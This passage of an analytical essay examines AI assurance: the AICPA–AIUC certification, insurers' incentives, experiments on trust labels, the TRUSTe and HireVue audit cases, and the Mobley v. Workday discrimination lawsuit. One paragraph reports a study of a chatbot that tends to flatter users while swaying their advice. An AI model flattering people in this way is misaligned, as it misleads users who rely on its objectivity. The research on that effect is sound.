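In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, whose firm stands to gain from the offering, says it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including technical tests of agents that AIUC repeats every quarter. She calls it promising but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are expert and independent.

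For a bank considering Larch's agent, the combination is more useful than either part alone. The accountant might find that former employees can still log in to Larch's servers, and the tester might find that a borrower can talk the agent into waiving a fee. The accountant must also follow the profession's independence rules or risk losing their licence. Those rules do not change AIUC's position as adviser, tester, certifier and insurer, so "independent" describes the accountant's half of the package better than AIUC's. "Comprehensive" also overstates what the package covers, since neither half requires anyone to show that the agent treats men and women equally in lending.

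The AICPA has proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the update is adopted, a buyer comparing reports from different years will need to check which criteria the accountant used.

### How an insurer's incentives differ

An auditor usually earns the same fee whether or not the agent later fails. A failure may damage the auditor's reputation or lead to a lawsuit, but both are uncertain, and a strict auditor may lose the client straight away. An insurer has a more direct reason to find faults, because it pays the claims.

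An insurer's financial reason to be strict depends on how much of the loss it bears. Suppose a strict examination costs $20,000 more than a lenient one and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 4% to 2%. The expected saving is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000, so an insurer that bears the whole loss comes out $20,000 ahead. Insurers often pass part of their risk to other insurers. One that has passed on three-quarters of it saves only $10,000, less than the extra cost of the examination, so it has no financial reason to be strict unless those other insurers require it. An auditor who is paid a fixed fee and bears none of the loss is $20,000 worse off for being strict.

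Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money directly if certified agents caused losses. That is a real difference, but only for agents that AIUC also insures, and only for the share of the losses it keeps. If a company buys the certificate without insurance, AIUC collects the fee and risks little more than its reputation. AIUC also earns the fee at once, while claims may arrive years later. That delay could tempt AIUC, a young company that needs to grow, to certify agents too easily.

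An insurer also cares only about harm that leads to a claim under the policy. A borrower whom Larch's agent overcharges by $500 may complain and get the money back. A woman whom the scoring program wrongly turns away will probably never learn why, so she will not sue, and the insurer loses nothing. Insurance therefore gives AIUC good reason to look for leaked data and unauthorised payments, where somebody notices the loss and has the means to pursue it. It protects people much less if they don't know a program has harmed them. An insurer can also protect itself without making anything safer, by raising the price, capping the payout or excluding a risk.

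### Exclusions and loss data

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI under general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Such clauses are optional for insurers, so one company may still have cover that its competitor has lost. A company whose ordinary policy excludes AI has more reason to buy a specialist policy and to get any certificate the specialist insurer requires.

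These exclusions suggest that some insurers are not yet confident they can price the risk. They are not evidence of how often AI agents fail, or of whether certified agents fail less. AIUC, Schellman, BSI and CompliancePoint describe the benefits of AIUC-1 but give no figures on losses.

Good figures on whether certification reduces claims would take time to collect. If 2% of uncertified agents caused a claim each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for careful companies, which are more likely to seek certificates and might have had fewer claims anyway. AIUC could reduce that problem by comparing agents that narrowly passed with agents that narrowly failed, or by following the same agents before and after companies fixed the faults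 found in its tests.

Researchers would also need companies to count failures in the same way. AIUC has urged financial institutions to adopt a common classification of AI incidents and near misses that records the cause, the harm, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. Insurers could add their claims to these records, along with each agent's version and certification status. AIUC is well placed to publish the first figures because it holds both the test results and its own customers' claims, though it would have an interest in how the figures turned out.

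## The TRUSTe seal and the HireVue audit in publicity

A certificate can win customers long before anyone knows whether certified products fail less often. If buyers believe it, its holder gains trust and a better reputation, two of the benefits that advocates of AI audits promise. Researchers have run experiments on whether labels make people trust AI more. Two older cases make it easier to judge whether that trust is deserved: the TRUSTe privacy seal for websites and the audit of HireVue's hiring software.

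### Experiments on certification labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant read about one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then explained the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate that requires an audit against 35 criteria, and asked participants to rate their trust again, imagining that the same systems had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

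The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In the largest of their three experiments, 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, read about fictional AI systems that assessed applications or recommended entertainment. People who read that a system had a certificate rated its competence about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read that it had none. They were also more willing to use it, by a little over half a point. The effect was about the same whether the stakes were high or low. In a smaller experiment with 232 people, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a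 plain label.

In the largest experiment, the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label". That sentence may have lowered their ratings. If it did, a label would add less in a market where nobody mentions its absence than it did in the experiment. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. So once one company has a label, its competitors have a reason to buy one, even if the audit wouldn't improve their products.

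Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no significant effect on trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, one had an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and one had an AI adviser with neither. (A fourth group had a human adviser.)

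| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate or proof | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results may differ from de Almeida's because Tausch and colleagues told participants what the certificate did not cover, which few advertisements do. Participants read that the certificate meant the adviser met certain standards and followed appropriate processes, but did "not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". They later learned whether their imaginary investment had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, and this affected their trust far more than the certificate had.

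The wording of a label may matter too. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. Overall acceptance hardly differed, but people in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to agree that the technology cares about their well-being. The definition they read mentioned caring about ethical norms, which may explain the result. Every participant read one of the two descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether a label is better than none.

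### More trust and better-placed trust

A rise in average trust helps sellers, but buyers benefit only if they come to trust good systems more than bad ones. If a label raises trust in every system equally, people will use more bad systems as well as more good ones. None of these experiments could detect whether trust rose more for good systems, because none compared labels on good and bad systems. A suitable experiment would give people both kinds to use, with labels from a careful or a careless certifier, and measure which systems they relied on.

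People's stated trust may also differ from their behavior. In an experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Certificates may work differently from warnings, but this result is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only ratings.

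People also misread labels. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label, and only two understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers intended. Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for websites that covered business and security practices. Shoppers took the seal as a sign that the products were good.

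The interviewees in the Swiss study wanted an independent body to award the label. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) agreed less on this, and some preferred self-certification.

### The TRUSTe seal

Website seals allow a better test, because researchers can check how certified sites behave. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy, charged companies up to $7,999 a year, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the web's most popular.

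Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
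| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

So sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. They still did worse when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's criteria differed from TRUSTe's. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four offenders Edelman had named was on its customer list by mistake and had never held a certificate, and that two others had left the program. The comparison still suggests that anyone who took the seal as a general sign of a safe website would have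 done better to ignore it, though it can't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the firms that most want a seal are the ones buyers have most reason to avoid. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown site that sells email addresses may gain many new users. A strict certifier would reject such a site or make it change. But TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so a doubtful firm could get the seal about as easily as an honest one.

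TRUSTe rarely corrected its mistakes. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. Of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe had received since January 2003, none led it to require a change at any member company.

If the seal was worthless as a guide, customers should eventually have ignored it and companies should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that many customers learn slowly, so later members could exploit the good name that honest early members had given the seal. The membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 members were. (The 5.4% above covers only popular sites.) However, Edelman had no records of past conduct and had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

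Companies with seals may well have profited from them. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison sites that found merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. In the sample, three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without its seal, but with so few failures the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the program to new applicants, so TRUSTe's lighter checks were evidently easier to sell.

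In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company each year, but between 2006 and January 2013 it failed to do so more than 1,000 times. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

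The FTC charged TRUSTe over its promises and did not accuse the companies with lapsed reviews of mistreating anyone's data. But a customer who saw the seal could not tell that the yearly check hadn't happened. "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers," the agency said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). In 1999 the FTC had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

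### How much a pass should raise trust

A buyer who sees a certificate needs to know how often bad products get one. Suppose 1,000 vendors sell hiring software, and 700 of them (70%) are sound. An auditor examines all 1,000 and passes 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. The chance that a vendor with a pass is sound is

P(sound | pass) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 79%

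The pass raises the buyer's confidence only from 70% to 79%. If the auditor passed just 10% of unsound vendors, the last term in the denominator would fall to 0.10 × 0.30, and a pass would raise the buyer's confidence to 96%.

A buyer would learn more from a fail by the lenient auditor than from a pass, since only 23% of the vendors it fails are sound, but vendors don't advertise failed audits.

The calculation changes if vendors can choose whether to apply. Suppose 90% of the unsound vendors apply but only 40% of the sound ones do, because the rest already have a good reputation.

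| Who is audited | Unsound vendors that pass | Sound passes | Unsound passes | Chance that a certified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| Only those that apply | 60% | 266 | 162 | 62% |
| Only those that apply | 10% | 266 | 27 | 91% |

With the lenient auditor and voluntary applications, certified vendors are less likely to be sound than vendors overall, 70% of which are sound. This happens even though the auditor is better than chance at telling good vendors from bad. TRUSTe's members were also worse than average. A buyer would do better to choose a vendor without a certificate, since 76% of those are sound. A strict audit remains valuable even when doubtful vendors are the most eager to apply.

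Buyers of AI can rarely do this calculation, because auditors seldom publish how many applicants they fail and nobody knows how many bad systems they pass. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) warn that without clear standards, claims that an AI product has been audited are hard to verify and may worsen bias and harm.

### HireVue's audit and its press release

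HireVue sells video interview software whose scoring tools analysed candidates' recorded answers and, in some versions, their facial movements. The US privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC that these methods were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticising harmful algorithms. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the company sought outside evaluations partly to build trust, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

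The audit took place in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made tests on people early in their careers, including students. Software scored each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, using video answers and a set of games. The highest-ranked candidates got an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and people reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the tests that HireVue tailored to individual clients, which might predict a candidate's sales or length of service. It wrote that its work "was not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms.

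ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked people how the software could fail them. It spoke to HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and agreed on remedies.

HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, usually because the answer was too short or inaudible. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to candidates from some ethnic groups than others, largely because minority candidates more often gave answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed that gap. ORCAA doesn't report whether the change helped those candidates get interviews.

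ORCAA concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This included a finding that the scores matched what trained human reviewers would have given. That is limited reassurance, because software that copies biased reviewers would also match them. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which remedies were in place.

On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results under a headline about leading the industry. It quoted the "work as advertised" sentence and mentioned that the audit concerned a test for early-career candidates. But it called this "a representative use case", though ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, HireVue had decided before the audit to end facial analysis in new tests. It announced that decision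 in the same press release, so readers could easily credit the audit with the change.

In a Fast Company article reposted by Low (2021), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution wrote that HireVue had mischaracterised the audit. *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (The Markup, 2021) reported that ORCAA had not examined the code or the training data, and that many people saw the announcement as a publicity stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Arthur sells bias monitoring, praised ORCAA's analysis but said that turning it into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

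HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had put no limits on ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She said the chosen test overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates took. HireVue also pointed out that it had published the report, though VentureBeat found that readers had to accept a legal agreement first. These are fair answers to the charge that HireVue hid something, but they don't explain why it called the case representative when its auditor had declined to.

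Nobody has published evidence of how the audit affected HireVue's sales. The audit drew press criticism that a more modest announcement might have avoided, but HireVue kept publicising audits. In April 2021 it released a second one, by Landers Workforce Science, which "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach" (HireVue, 2021). In January 2023 it advertised itself as a leader in fair hiring on the grounds that it had hired DCI Consulting to do a bias audit of the kind New York City was about to require (HireVue, 2023). That audit had only just begun and had no results.

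Complaints about HireVue's software also continued. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal employment commission on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman. Intuit had refused her a promotion after a HireVue video interview. Both companies denied the allegations. In 2020 ORCAA had noted that HireVue's research on accents was unfinished and that the company often had no data on disability.

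### The pymetrics audit

In 2021, researchers at Northeastern University published an audit of pymetrics, another maker of hiring software. Pymetrics assesses candidates through simple games. The researchers asked narrower, more technical questions than ORCAA: whether the company's software correctly checked its models against the four-fifths rule, and whether mistakes or tampering could defeat the check.

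University researchers had access to Pymetrics's source code and found it largely free of social bias, according to *Who audits the auditors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Pymetrics paid for the audit, but its agreement with the university let the researchers publish whatever they found. Some Pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper, which is a reason to read it with care, though it describes the methods in enough detail for other experts to criticise them.

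This audit provides better evidence than HireVue's that a particular safeguard against bias worked. It did not examine whether the games identify the best applicants, so an employer could not have learned from it whether pymetrics would improve its hiring. Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, told HR Brew in 2022 that a study of whether the games identify the best applicants was under review.

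ORCAA asked people and heard that candidates don't understand what a test assesses and that the instructions fail to prepare them. Inspecting code is unlikely to reveal either problem, so a thorough audit would use both methods.

### In defence of voluntary audits

ORCAA argued that HireVue deserved credit because it had no obligation to commission an audit and most companies never do. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turn her down because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they can't fix. If the press attacks every company that publishes a partial audit, fewer companies will risk one. But HireVue's critics objected more to broad claims about the audit than to its narrow scope, and a company can avoid that criticism by quoting the limits its auditor stated along with the praise.

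Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who propose independent certification for AI, offer a more ambitious defence. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount them all, so sellers get no reward for quality. They cite a survey of 56 venture capitalists, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought they had the in-house expertise to judge such practices. A credible certificate would let these investors recognise good practices and pay for them.

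The TRUSTe case is a problem for this argument because the certificate itself became an unreliable sign of quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not discuss the possibility that questionable companies will be the most eager to apply, though parts of their proposal would help. They want higher tiers of certification to require stronger evidence of how a system affects people in use, which the vendor of a bad system would struggle to supply. They also want large buyers, investors and insurers to consider certificates. If every serious customer demanded one, good vendors would have to apply too, and the market would move from the lower half of the table above towards the upper half. SOC 2 reports spread this way, because buyers demanded them, without a law requiring them.

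The weak point of the scheme that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose is its lowest tier, which would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce. This keeps the cost down but also makes it the easiest tier for a questionable company to reach. Customers who see a logo on a website may not notice which tier it stands for. Requiring certificates for sales would also put more pressure on certifiers to be lenient, since a refusal could put a client out of business. To limit this pressure, Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, disclose their methods, and undergo regular checks that they reach similar verdicts. Certifiers will find it hard to avoid conflicts of interest if they depend on applicants' fees, as TRUSTe did.

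Certifiers could make their certificates more believable by publishing how many applicants they refuse and how many certificates they withdraw. A refusal rate alone doesn't show how strict an auditor is, since its applicants may all be good or all bad. Researchers would also need to run the same tests on certified and uncertified systems, as Edelman did with websites, to see which behave better.

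## The Workday lawsuit and the legal effect of audits

Advocates of AI audits also promise that an audited company will face less legal liability. *Mobley v. Workday*, a US discrimination lawsuit, is a useful test of that promise. Workday checks its hiring software for bias and has paid for outside assessments, but may still face claims from a very large number of job applicants. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

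### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and been turned down every time. One job closely matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection less than an hour later.

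In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that its screening tools were trained on biased data and disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. His résumé gave his college and the year he graduated, which a program could treat as signs of race and age. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded test, and he argues that people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on such tests.

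### Software vendors as agents

Workday argued that federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, not to companies that sell them software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file a more detailed one, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

That July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation,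 partly because Workday's website advertised software that could move candidates forward or "disposition" them automatically.

Under the ruling, a software seller is not an agent if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose, as a spreadsheet does when it sorts a column.

Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact (another name for adverse impact) to proceed, which require no proof of intent. Good intentions do not rebut a disparate impact claim, so an audit is less useful to Workday than it would be in a case about carelessness or bad motives.

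### The collective and the November filings

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim as a "collective", whose members must each opt in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them. The AI must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. Lin left the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation. Candidate Skills Match, one of the tools in dispute, rates applicants from "strong" to "low", and she asked whether any rating below "strong" meant that the tool did not recommend the applicant.

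The standard at this stage is lenient, and certification only results in applicants receiving a notice. Workday warned that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, because 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection on its platform. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, repeats the figure as a measure of the collective's possible size. Lin had already pointed out that the figure ignores the limits in her definition. It also includes rejections that employers made without using AI.

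Sellers reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she refused to let Workday make an early appeal of a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that applicants report the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500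 that had not. The second argument is weak because the two groups of employers may have had different jobs and applicants, and declarations from people who chose to join a lawsuit are a poor sample for comparing them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Workday's certificates and tests

Workday (2025) announced two outside assessments of its AI governance program on 12 June 2025, four weeks after the ruling on the collective. According to the company's blog, Schellman certified the program to ISO/IEC 42001, and the cybersecurity firm Coalfire attested that it follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST.

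| Examination | Carried out by | Subject | Part in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (announced 2025) | Schellman | How Workday manages AI | None apparent |
| NIST framework attestation (announced 2025) | Coalfire | Workday's AI processes | None apparent |
| New York City bias audit (2023) | Outside consultant | Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a job | Plaintiffs cited the release of test data to an outside auditor |
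| Internal bias tests | Workday, under its lawyers' direction | Candidate Skills Match | Plaintiffs sought the data, code and results and lost |

Neither the certificate nor the attestation would help Workday much on the central question of whether its tools disadvantage older, Black or disabled applicants. Both concern procedures, and Workday obtained them almost five years after the start of the period the age claim covers.

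The New York audit is more relevant to the lawsuit because HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, made Spotlight, and Lin included HiredScore's tools in the collective. But the calculations New York requires leave out age and disability, so even a perfect result would not be evidence against those claims.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, the maker of hiring games that researchers at Northeastern University audited. Workday told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

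### Evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, an audit is more persuasive evidence of reasonable care if it covered the product and the fault in question, and if the company acted on the findings. If Larch were sued for negligence over its loan-scoring program, for example, a court would learn more from a test of the scores than from a certificate for Larch's record-keeping.

Care matters less in a disparate-impact case. An employer whose tool disadvantages women can defend itself under federal law by proving that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business. An audit of impact ratios doesn't address that defense, but a study of whether high scorers do the job well would.

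An audit can be more useful against an age claim, because an employer may argue that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". Under federal regulations, the considerations relevant to this defense include whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce the harm. California's employment rules also give weight to anti-bias testing. In cases of intentional discrimination, an employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law can protect it from punitive damages for a manager's actions. In each situation, an audit is one piece of evidence, and the other side can challenge its scope, date and independence.

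### Proof of knowledge

An audit that finds a problem also establishes that the company knew about it by a certain date. The law firm Cooley, which advises AI companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

The court's 2024 ruling cites a Supreme Court case holding that intentional discrimination requires more than knowing about a disparity. But a company that learns of a disparity and keeps the tool without a good reason makes it easier for a jury to infer intent. Knowledge can also increase damages. In an age case, an employer that knew it was breaking the law, or recklessly disregarded the possibility, may have to pay double the lost wages.

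Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine that a vendor knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers that buy it don't. The lawyer accepted that no one could accuse the employers of intentional discrimination unless they knew. Lin reasoned that without liability for agents, no one would be held responsible. If the vendor gave the employers an audit that revealed the problem, they could no longer say they didn't know.

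Workday's own hiring has become relevant for the same reason. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered the company to hand over equal-employment documents it had prepared for federal agencies. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the documents are relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities.

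### Disclosure and attorney-client privilege

In US litigation, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, including audit reports. The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an employer can't withhold its applicant records just because it emailed them to a lawyer.

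Mobley's lawyers had been seeking Workday's bias-testing data since at least May 2025. In a discovery order that month, Beeler accepted Workday's statement that no data existed on the group membership of the people used to evaluate the models for bias (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025)). That is surprising for a company that tests for bias, although a tester can estimate people's groups or use invented applicants. Beeler asked for further arguments about the other audit documents, but the plaintiffs never filed theirs. In January 2026 Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel for the past seven months" (*Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026)).

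They tried again in April. On 29 May Beeler ruled that privilege covered the data, code and results from the tests of Candidate Skills Match. According to Maatman and colleagues, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* adds that Beeler followed an earlier case in which lawyers' choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it were privileged, but the raw data was not. Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June.

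The plaintiffs had argued that Workday gave up its privilege by advertising its bias tests in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed and had done so outside the lawsuit. If Workday used the results in its defence, for example by telling a jury that the tests had found no bias, it would probably have to show the plaintiffs the data.

Privilege is also a poor fit for third-party audits. An audit earns public trust when an independent auditor publishes the findings or sends them to a regulator, but either step weakens the argument that the work was confidential legal advice. Gafni (2026), in *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick*, a post on a hiring vendor's blog, writes that Workday did not claim privilege over the 2023 New York audit of Spotlight. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to run two sets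 of tests, one for their lawyers and one to disclose. Both law firms, which advise employers, recommend setting up tests so that privilege will apply. That may be good advice for a client, but it may keep the most candid results from the public.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. The plaintiffs must get it from employers, some of which have told them to ask Workday. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs have obtained does not include age, so their expert has not analysed it. Privilege over the vendor's tests matters more in such a case, because outsiders can't easily repeat the tests themselves.

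### Misleading statements about a result

A company can create a new legal problem by exaggerating an audit. US law prohibits deceptive advertising, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias, and IntelliVision settled. The FTC's case against TRUSTe was about a certifier's statements, but the same law covers companies that buy certificates.

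An accurate statement can still mislead. Suppose Larch advertises that its program "passed an independent bias audit". The program did pass on the impact ratio, but if Larch also knows about the 12-point gap in rejections of creditworthy applicants, a bank could fairly complain that the advertisement left out the most important result. Larch would be safer if it named the measure, the version and the date.

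Workday told reporters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". Nothing in the lawsuit shows this is false, but readers can't check it while the results of the main tests are privileged.

### Texas and Colorado

Some lawmakers have tried to make the legal benefit of good practice more predictable. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to unlawfully discriminate. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through testing or certain other means. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework.

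Following a framework isn't enough for the defence in Texas, because the company must also have found the violation. The statute doesn't require an outside auditor. Only the state's attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. Under the act, disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so most of what a bias audit measures can't establish a violation by itself. Workday's certificate and attestation might support the defence in Texas, but a state-law defence doesn't apply to Mobley's federal claims.

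Colorado's broader AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. If they followed the act's rules on risk management, assessments and notices, a court would presume they had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company could base its risk management on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate would have had direct legal value.

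The presumption never took effect. Colorado postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it that year with a narrower law centred on notice and disclosure, which has neither the general duty of care nor the presumption attached to it. Companies that had prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 with the Colorado act in mind keep whatever they learned, but they don't get the legal protection.

Colorado's presumption would have favoured a company with complete procedures, even if those procedures had missed the bias. The Texas defence favours a company that finds its own violation, which is closer to what an audit is supposed to achieve, but it covers far fewer kinds of wrongdoing.

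### An impact ratio of 0.72

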